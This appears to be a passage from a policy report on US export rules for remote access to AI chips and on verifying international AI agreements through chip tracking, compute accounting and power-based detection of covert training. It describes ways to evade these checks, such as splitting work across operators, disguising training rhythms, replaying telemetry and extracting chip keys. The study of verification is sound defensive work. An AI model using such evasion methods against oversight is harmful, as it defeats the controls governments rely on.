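The same cluster would be slow at training a large model. With 16-bit numbers and at 40% of peak speed, which is reasonable for training, it would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take nearly 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The American limit is therefore quite strict for a company training an advanced model but generous for one running a model it already has.

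A measure designed for inference would probably also include memory speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the rule treats them as equal, but the H200 reads its memory over 40% faster and can often generate more tokens. BIS has used memory speed in its January 2026 policy on sales to China, which applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

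Splitting the work across sites is also much easier for inference than for training. The rule adds up computing power within one data centre or a linked group of them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at every one, as long as it was not the main user at any of them. It would struggle to train a single model on these 3,500 chips, because chips used for training must exchange data constantly. For inference, it could put a copy of the model at each site and send each query to whichever site was free. BIS might argue that the customer's own software had linked the sites "digitally", but each operator would see only its own part.

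### How customer checks work

The rule requires the data centre to check its customers and the supplier to check that the data centre has done so. Banks have long made similar checks, called "know your customer", to find out who really owns the money in an account.

A careful operator would first ask a new customer for its registration documents, its owners' names and the location of its ultimate parent. It would ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to resell any. It would then add up the computing power it provided to each group of related companies across its linked sites. Katten also recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers or cut them off.

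The supplier does not have to repeat this work, but it must obtain enough information about the checks to show BIS. If a data centre refuses or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives operators a strong reason to provide it, even in countries where no law requires them to. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

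These checks suit a long training job. A customer that wants a thousand chips for three months usually has to reserve them in advance and negotiate a contract. That gives the operator time to investigate, and the contract easily covers the cost of doing so. Once the job begins, the customer occupies the same chips for weeks, so the operator is very likely to notice.

These checks can also work for inference when a Chinese company rents a large block of chips to run its own model, because the contract looks much the same as one for training. They become much harder when customers share a service and pay by the token. A model provider may have many thousands of accounts, and each query lasts seconds. No customer has "access to 12,000,000 TPP" in any obvious sense, because each uses a changing fraction of shared chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "remote access", which leaves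 room for disagreement over these services.

Suppose a provider lets a new account send 50 requests a minute, each using 2,000 tokens. Running constantly, the account could use 144 million tokens a day. About 1,100 such accounts would use as much as the cluster in the estimate above. A full ownership check on each could cost more than some accounts are worth. The provider might notice that the accounts shared a payment card or sent similar prompts, but a patient buyer would spread them over several providers and resellers, none of which would see the total.

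Resellers can also hide who is using the computing power. If an application company buys access to a model and builds a translation tool on it, the model provider sees one customer, and the data centre that rents chips to the model provider may see only the provider, even if the tool's largest user is in Shenzhen. The look-through to indirect customers is meant to catch such arrangements, but it works only if each company in the chain knows its own customers and is willing to name them.

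Colocation companies provide a data center's building, power and cooling, and their tenants bring the servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), says these companies may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Most Malaysian operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

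### Whether BIS has the authority

For years BIS told cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that a company renting out capacity does not send its customer any goods, software or technology. American export law developed around things that cross borders. When a Chinese customer rents a chip in Malaysia, the customer receives the results of a calculation while the chip stays in Malaysia.

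The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to cover access to controlled technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. Despite this apparent view, BIS then acted without one.

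The administration calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the passage from TechCrunch. This description has some merit, because the rule mostly regulates hardware and export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. When a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies, BIS is regulating an ordinary export.

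The legal case is weaker for chips already in place. A foreign operator that keeps serving an existing customer does not export or transfer anything in the usual sense. WilmerHale notes that the 90-day provision does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The new reading of the 2023 rule is also open to challenge, because BIS says the 50% test has applied all along and asks companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions about past deployments "contestable".

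Operators may comply regardless of how a court would rule. An operator that wants next year's chips has to stay on good terms with the agency that can stop the shipment, and most operators care more about that than about winning a dispute over the meaning of "transfer". The threat of a blocked shipment matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs or can buy them elsewhere.

### China's objection

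China responded on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the second phrase being Beijing's usual term for American laws that apply abroad. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks.

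The objection has some force in principle. The rule governs a contract between, for example, a Malaysian data center operator and a Chinese customer, and the US connection is that the chips are subject to US export law. China's position would be stronger if China did not also claim authority over its companies' data abroad.

The rule came at a poor time for anyone hoping for an agreement. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, in The Straits Times, noted that the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen days later and that a trade truce was set to expire in January. Officials were also preparing for their first dialogue on AI safety, where Chinese officials would be discussing shared risks with a government that had just tried to cut their companies' access to computing power.

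### Malaysia's position

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a quarrel with either side. Data centres made up 35.2% of the investment it approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said operators should comply with the American rule. But the government has also asked Washington to explain the licences and how the rule treats services to third parties. It plans to notify all 117 approved data centre projects only once it officially receives the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

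Malaysia was already planning its own disclosure law before the American rule appeared. On 12 November, Johari said that data centres would have to report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. His main worry was smuggling, in which chips enter Malaysia and leave again. The American rule is about chips that stay in Malaysia and serve customers elsewhere. A data centre could account for every chip it imported and still rent all of them to a company in Hangzhou.

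The ministry has also begun to collect information about customers, but in late November it still had no details of operators' customers in China. Operators had never had to provide them. The government expects to put its data centre bill before parliament in 2027, and the American deadline is in February of that year. Many operators may therefore have to decide whether they need an American licence before Malaysian law requires them to disclose anything.

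The disclosures will cover only chips subject to US export controls. This spares operators some paperwork and gives Washington most of what it wants, but it will not give Malaysia a complete record of the AI computing on its territory. If a Chinese company installed Huawei chips in Johor, they might not appear in the register. The United States claims some control over these chips too, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US export rules. Malaysia has not said it will enforce that warning.

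### What the rule can achieve without an agreement

The US government put this control in place within days, while a treaty clause might take years to negotiate. The rule should make it harder for Chinese companies to rent thousands of advanced chips openly from large operators. BIS will also learn a lot about who owns the chips in South-East Asia and who rents them. These are gains for the United States, particularly in slowing large training runs.

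The gains are smaller for inference. Chinese companies can still run models at home, rent below the threshold, split their work among operators, or use a model that someone else hosts. The rule gives nobody a way to check which model is running or what it is doing. It also drops the Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters. The administration has used other powers to limit access to models themselves, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* mentions that in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

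China has no reason to help, because the November rule requires nothing of the United States in return. In the sample agreement between two states, each party would list the models at its own sites and could ask the other for records. Under the November rule, a Chinese company that reveals its ownership gains only the chance to apply for a licence. Its government may well prefer that the company hide its ownership or buy Chinese chips.

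A unilateral rule is also easy to reverse. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued a worldwide licensing system, stopped enforcing it, reopened some sales to China and then restricted rentals. BIS (2026) describes the latest rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided. A host country that builds an inspection system around such a rule has to consider that the next administration or trade deal might remove it.

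Yet the United States needs considerable help from host governments. It can question American operators directly, and they account for nearly half of the investment in the foreign data centres that Richardson and colleagues counted. For other operators, it depends on what suppliers can learn. Only the host government can send inspectors into a data centre or override a confidentiality agreement. It also controls the company register, which an operator may need to find out who is behind a local shell company.

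Washington has mostly used penalties to encourage cooperation. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. It could also add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List, which cuts them off from American goods unless they get a licence. The only reward is indirect, in that BIS will consider the quality of a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when it decides on licences for the five countries.

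That may be enough to make Malaysia count chips. It is less likely to persuade Malaysia to tell a foreign government which companies rent them, since some of its largest investors are Chinese. Johari has offered a compromise in which American officials who want confirmation can ask the Malaysian government. To answer, Malaysia would first have to collect the customer data, and Washington would then have to trust what Malaysia told it.

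## Finding the chips and accounting for their use

Malaysia's planned register would list the AI chips that data centres import. A treaty partner would want to know much more, and Baker and colleagues divide verification into four goals. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared outputs came from the declared model, and that the model has the properties the agreement requires, such as passing a safety test. To check for undeclared computing, they also have to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing at known sites, and that there are no hidden sites.

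A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks, so an agreement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Perfect tests of declared models would achieve little if the state could run a forbidden model on chips that nobody knew about. It could also do some undeclared work at known sites and some at hidden ones, keeping each amount below the threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half the overall limit.

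### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors can find hidden sites by searching for suspicious buildings or by tracking the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on the chips. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI, and assumed that governments would try hard to cheat.

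Their main reason is that a site doesn't have to be large to matter. A group of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts when they wrote, so a government could put the chips inside an ordinary one. The power needed for a given amount of computing also falls as chips improve. If it fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, the same computing would need a quarter of the power after three years.

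Searching buildings would also waste much of the inspectors' time. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. Some of the buildings housed classified government networks. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

Baker and colleagues describe how tracking could work. Each chip would have an identity that is hard to forge, and its owners would report its location from manufacture until destruction. Inspectors would visit a random sample to check that each chip was at its reported location.

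Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a fairly small random sample. Suppose a register lists two million chips and a state has diverted 1% of them, or 20,000. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99^300). They would have to reach the chips before the state could bring any back, and recognise any substitute with a copied identity.

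Sampling can't find chips that never entered the register. Companies had already installed millions of chips before anyone proposed a register, and Baker and colleagues say only that inspectors could perhaps trace many of them afterwards. A state with its own chip factories could also remove chips before they received an identity, unless it allowed foreign inspectors into the factories.

### Inspections, satellites and location checks

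MIRI's *Summary* of the report says inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, under terms similar to those of the START nuclear treaties. They could also check a building's design during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. All this requires the host's consent. At an undeclared site, inspectors would first need a reason to ask for entry.

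Satellite images may show a data centre's construction, and infrared images may show its waste heat. Baker and colleagues treat such images only as a supplement, because a state could build underground or even underwater. But few companies have built an underwater data centre, and hiring one would risk exposure because more people would know about the site.

A location check can cover a chip continuously without a visit. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the private key the chip uses to sign its replies. A government that extracted the key could leave a small device in the permitted country to answer for the chip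 while the chip worked elsewhere.

Nvidia already has a commercial tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which monitors more than 100,000 of its chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers install the software themselves, and it estimates a chip's location from network delays and data about the hardware (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). That should help Nvidia spot a reseller whose chips have left Malaysia. But a government that controlled the machines could feed the software false data or keep some machines off the network.

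### How many chips have already gone missing

Smuggling gives some idea of how well anyone can track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the figure in two ways. It added up known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for undetected ones, which gave a median of about 530,000 chips. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the likely sales per seller, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. The public cases cover nearly 300,000 chips, but most have not yet been proved in court, and two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI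 thinks authorities and journalists may have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips.

One of the two cases concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In early November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still defending Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips.

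Huang was less confident before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres or cloud providers, and that the diversion happened further along, among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

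The American authorities had unusually good access in this case. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June. Seventeen months later, the criminal investigation was still open. A treaty inspector could have to answer the same question about 50,000 chips without help from the seller or the local police.

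An agreement would change some of the incentives to hide chips. Chinese buyers now have to hide their purchases from Washington, although selling restricted chips is legal inside China. If the two governments agreed to register all chips, Beijing would have to declare the smuggled ones, and it would be more likely to do so if Washington promised not to punish the buyers. But if Beijing declared 700,000, Washington could not tell whether that was all of them or less than half. Epoch AI's low and high figures differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 sites at a threshold of 10,000.

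### Accounting for 7.2 million chip-hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether the operator has reported everything the chips did. In compute accounting, they compare the chip-hours available at a site with the chip-hours its declared work would have taken. A large remainder suggests undeclared work.

Take a site with 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days it has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares that it generated 50 trillion tokens with a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that comes to 4 × 10^24 operations. Inspectors would need other evidence that this work really took place, for instance by running a sample of it again. They can then work out how long it should have taken:

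chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

An H100 can perform up to about 7.1 × 10^18 operations an hour with 8-bit numbers. Most of the difficulty in accounting for a chip's use comes from utilisation, the share of this peak that goes into useful work. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

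| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Equivalent in chips running all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7.0 million | 0.2 million | 250 |
| 10% | 5.6 million | 1.6 million | 2,200 |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 4.4 million | 6,100 |

If the operator says it runs at 8% efficiency, the declared work accounts for nearly all of its chips. But if it actually achieves 20%, the declared work needs fewer than 4,000 chips, and the remaining 6,100 could generate another 78 trillion tokens in the month, well over the declared total. If the inspectors assume 20% and the operator actually runs at 8%, they will accuse an honest operator of hiding more than half its computing.

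Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume a high utilisation, so that an operator gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient. To limit false alarms, inspectors could base the figure on similar sites and on models of how the hardware behaves. They could also help an inefficient operator to improve, perhaps with payment. But an operator may have good reasons for low utilisation. A service that promises quick answers can't always wait to process many queries together, and demand may fall at night. Electricity meters could confirm that some chips were switched off, and inspectors would subtract those hours from the 7.2 million.

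Chip use is harder to account for in inference than in training. Training runs commonly reach about 50% of the chips' peak performance, so inspectors know roughly what to expect, but the efficiency of a text service depends on its users. Many services also save the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another query begins with the same text. If inspectors counted that processing as new work each time, they would overestimate the chip-hours the operator used.

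A gap in one month would justify questions more than penalties. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then look at particular machines or demand more intrusive checks if the gap persisted. Even a good method will leave some margin of error, which could hide more work at a larger site. An error of 10% could hide the work of 1,000 chips at a site with 10,000, and of 10,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

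### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Data centre staff may know things that no register or meter would reveal. Baker and colleagues propose drawing on this knowledge through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. All three need little new technology, so states could use them sooner than secure chips or new sensors.

A whistleblower programme would have to protect people from their own government. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state regularly send employees to an office secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. An employee could read the declarations relevant to their job on a guarded computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. A technician who knew of no violation might still notice that a hall declared as holding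 10,000 chips holds 12,000.

States could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. To discourage false accusations, inspectors could pay only for reports they had independently confirmed.

Interviews may catch even people who want to reveal nothing, because colleagues who lie have to keep their stories consistent. However, a state could rehearse the interviewees. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

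Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. States with weaker agencies might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but they would find the evidence hard to check, because governments seldom want to explain how they intercepted a message.

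How well any of this would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Training a leading model involves many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and a ministry could give the job to a dozen engineers it had vetted and kept under surveillance. The number will fall further as AI takes over engineering work. An engineer in either country who reported a secret military project to the rival's inspectors would also risk prison.

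### Which inference stays visible

Baker and colleagues set a threshold of thousands of chips for several months. A large training run easily meets it, but inference often doesn't, because an operator can divide the work among small sites.

If the 40-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimates fits on a single server of eight H100s, the server can generate about 1.7 billion tokens a day at 10% utilisation, enough for 34 of AISI's longest attempts at a cyber task, at 50 million tokens each. A state with 5,000 H100s could divide them among 100 sites, each using about 60 kilowatts, and satellite imagery would not distinguish those sites from ordinary buildings.

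Buyers can obtain this many chips without attracting much attention. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that between July 2025 and January 2026 Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, enough to fill seven servers, as part of much larger contracts.

Short jobs are also hard to detect, even at a declared site. Suppose an operator took 5,000 of the 10,000 chips in the accounting example and ran a forbidden model on them for two days. This would use 240,000 chip-hours, or 3.3% of the month's total, which is well within the likely error. In that time the chips could make about 43,000 of the same long attempts.

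The methods work best for inference that is large and sustained. A company serving hundreds of millions of people needs many chips, and its product is public. If a government secretly ran agents on tens of thousands of chips for months at declared sites, it would probably leave a gap in the accounts of chip use there. At hidden sites, it would need many unregistered chips, and everyone who installed and maintained them would have to keep the secret. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing, though the Megaspeed case suggests that proving anything could take years.

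Whether inspectors could find a group of about a hundred to a few thousand chips depends largely on when the owner obtained them. A register that tracked chips from the factory could reveal that new ones were missing. To find chips sold before the register began, inspectors would need an informant or some luck. A few servers in an office are practically impossible to detect, as are small models on gaming computers. Scher and Thiergart note that some models already run on a laptop. Governments would have to monitor consumer hardware to find such uses. Baker and colleagues exclude that hardware from their scheme, partly because monitoring it would be intrusive.

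They do see one possible way to cover small uses of an advanced model. If security features in the chips, or devices on the network between them, could show that every copy of the model stayed encrypted on monitored hardware, inspectors would not have to search for copies elsewhere. The owner would have to protect the model from the start, so this would not work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

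## Telling inference from training in a declared data centre

Compute accounting may leave thousands of chips unexplained at a declared site, and a treaty partner would worry most that the operator was using them to train a new model. The 10,000 H100s in the accounting example could reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. An operator that had declared the site as an inference service would have to show that it was not using the chips for training.

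Proof that a data centre ran only inference matters most under an agreement that limits training but not inference. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule on development alone needs less checking. Inspectors establish how much computing went into development and examine only that part closely. A site that could show it ran only inference would therefore avoid the most intrusive checks. Similarly, under a rule on inference, inspectors could set aside the chips used for training.

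Ideally, inspectors would tell inference from training without reading any code or seeing a model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard code and parameters as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

### How training differs physically

Inspectors learn little from the type of chip, because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic and an H100 does both well. Some companies sell chips meant for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, but Scher and Thiergart cite a case of someone adapting it for training. A treaty would need chips deliberately designed to be bad at training. Even after these were developed, which Scher and Thiergart thought might take one to four years, millions of general-purpose chips would still be in use.

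During inference, the chips run a forward pass, which sends text through the model's layers to produce the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates gradients, the adjustments to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as reading it during inference.

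In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different batches of data and must combine their gradients before the next step. They compute together, pause to communicate, and compute again, about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI data centres, describes an H100's power draw dropping by 80% within milliseconds when a pause begins. The power draw of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

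An inference service with many users lacks the steady rhythm of training. Queries arrive at irregular times and vary in length, and the software adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. The power draw still fluctuates a good deal, but over a broad range of frequencies.

### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigated whether inspectors could detect this rhythm with a meter on a data centre's power supply. Inspectors could own the meter, add it to an existing building and seal it against tampering, so they would not have to trust the operator's chips or software.

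Companies keep measurements of whole data centres private, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw. They took the training part from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of how data centres affect grid stability. In that model, computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle and power falls by about 30% during the pauses. This is a much smaller drop than in *EasyRider*, so the simulation probably does not exaggerate the signal. The inference part is weaker because the researchers had to build it themselves and, although they made it deliberately noisy, have not compared it with a real service.

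The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. In the simulations, the detection rate of a test that looks for one fixed frequency fell from 98% with no drift to 23% with moderate drift.

Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method for tracking a wandering signal, which researchers had developed for sonar and later used in searches for gravitational waves. The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the median for that frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

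score = (total contrast along the path − total jumps) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the median. Moving to a neighbouring frequency between frames counts as a jump of one. A path that follows a real rhythm has high contrast and few jumps, whereas a path through random fluctuations can reach the strong points only by jumping around, and the penalties for those jumps cancel out the contrast it gains.

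The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it. At that setting, the detector found every undisguised training run with moderate drift and 96% of runs with the most drift they tested. The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

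The detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested, which covered eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. The most effective disguise hid 73% of windows. In tests with a small language model, training to the same standard took 93% more computing with this disguise. Another disguise hid 55% of windows and required 267% more computing.

At the site with 10,000 H100s, the first of these would lengthen a 29-day run to about 56 days, and the second would lengthen it to about 107. Such delays might be intolerable to a company racing its competitors but acceptable to a government. In discussing a different safeguard, Scher and Thiergart advised planning for states willing to pay more than the original cost of training to cheat in secret. The slowdown estimates are also uncertain, because the test model had only 30 million parameters.

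### Why one alarm proves little

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows. An honest site would therefore set off about three false alarms a day:

288 × 0.01 = 2.88

If a detector checks a site 288 times a day and wrongly flags inference as training in 1% of checks, an honest site would get through a whole day without a false alarm only about 6% of the time (0.99^288). Across 100 honest sites, inspectors would receive nearly 290 false alarms a day. They could raise the detection threshold, but the detector would then miss more of the disguised training runs.

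A better approach is to combine the windows. If a disguised run shows up in 27% of windows, it causes about 78 alarms a day instead of 3, and inspectors can easily see the difference. Kimpson and colleagues use a more careful version of this idea. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 windows known to contain no large training run, and calculate *p*, roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. Each window then receives a weight:

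weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window in the middle of the range (p = 0.5) has a weight of about 0.7, while one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 5. The detector multiplies the weights together through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at the edge of the top 1% would trigger the alarm. After a single window at that level, about five ordinary windows bring the product back below 1.

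This test raised false alarms on 3 of 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. If inspectors restarted it every morning at 100 honest sites, they could expect about one false alarm a week, which a small team could follow up. This estimate assumes that a false alarm on one day does not make one more likely the next. At a real site, a persistent but innocent pattern might cause many in a row.

Against the most effective disguise, the test caught 44% of training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not help much with the remaining 13%, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs looked so much like inference that the test would probably never flag them. The test caught every run that used the more expensive disguise within six hours. A state that knew how the detector worked might evade it more often than these averages suggest.

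### Innocent rhythms and smoothed power

The detector looks for a steady rhythm in the power supply, but work other than training can also produce one. Some operators process prompts on separate servers, which may repeat the same cycle under constant load. Large batches of non-urgent queries can too. Kimpson and colleagues also found a slow oscillation from the power-management circuit of an Nvidia A100. Inspectors would have to study each site and list its known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments.

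An agreement might also allow a site to do some fine-tuning or small training runs. The detector would detect these but could not measure their size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses total power to set an upper limit on hidden computing. This limit constrains a cheating operator only weakly, but it is much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

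Power-smoothing equipment is a bigger practical problem. Sudden swings of many megawatts can destabilise the electricity grid, and some data centre projects have already been rejected because of this risk. The *EasyRider* design builds smoothing into each rack of servers, so that the site's draw from the grid changes gradually, over tens of seconds. This would also remove a one-second rhythm from the reading at the edge of the site. Inspectors would have to put their meters between the smoothing equipment and the chips, which could mean one in every rack instead of one per building. An honest operator might have installed the equipment at the grid company's request, so its presence would not be evidence of cheating.

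### Measurements on real chips

Researchers have not yet tested this kind of detection on a large working cluster. They have measured individual chips and small groups, where the signal is much clearer.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second, millions of times more than the facility meter needs. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second samples, then trained a classifier that separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

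The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When the classifier had been trained on the other disguises but not the one being tested, it detected at least 99% of samples for three of the four. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed both the disguises and the added rule, and a government would have more time and money to find a disguise they had missed.

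Nvidia chips also take their own readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these readings, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If inspectors applied that rate to consecutive half-minute windows, a single chip that did no training would cause about 88 false alarms a day, so they would have to combine the results here too.

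Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. In the last round, the person hiding the training knew exactly how the previous classifier worked. The improved classifier caught 43% to 87% of these attempts when it had not been trained on that disguise, and all of them when it had. It did better on jobs that used several chips, catching at least 99.6%. The multi-chip result matters more for a treaty, since nobody trains a leading model on one chip, but the largest of these jobs ran on only eight.

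This method is weak because the operator's own software reports the readings. A government could send inspectors false readings, or replay real ones from a permitted job, and a better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that the chips would need a protected way to take and sign the readings. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it, and a site with 10,000 chips might need thousands of probes.

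All these classifiers have to learn what training looks like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method Scher and Thiergart had suggested, in which inspectors record a chip's supply current while it does the work its operator has declared, and later raise an alarm whenever the current looks different. The inspectors don't need examples of forbidden work, and an operator trying to disguise such work has to make it closely resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training.

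Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 chip. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for most of that time and spent less than half an hour generating text. With so little data, the false alarm rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour.

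The method depends on the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the detector raised the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would at least have noticed the mistake. Another faulty version missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on honest work. Inspectors could have discovered this fault by running some training themselves, since the detector flagged only 0.17% of it, but such a test will not reveal every fault. Inspectors would also have to supervise the recording to make sure the chip did only the declared work, and repeat it on several days, because a detector using one day's recording wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on the other days.

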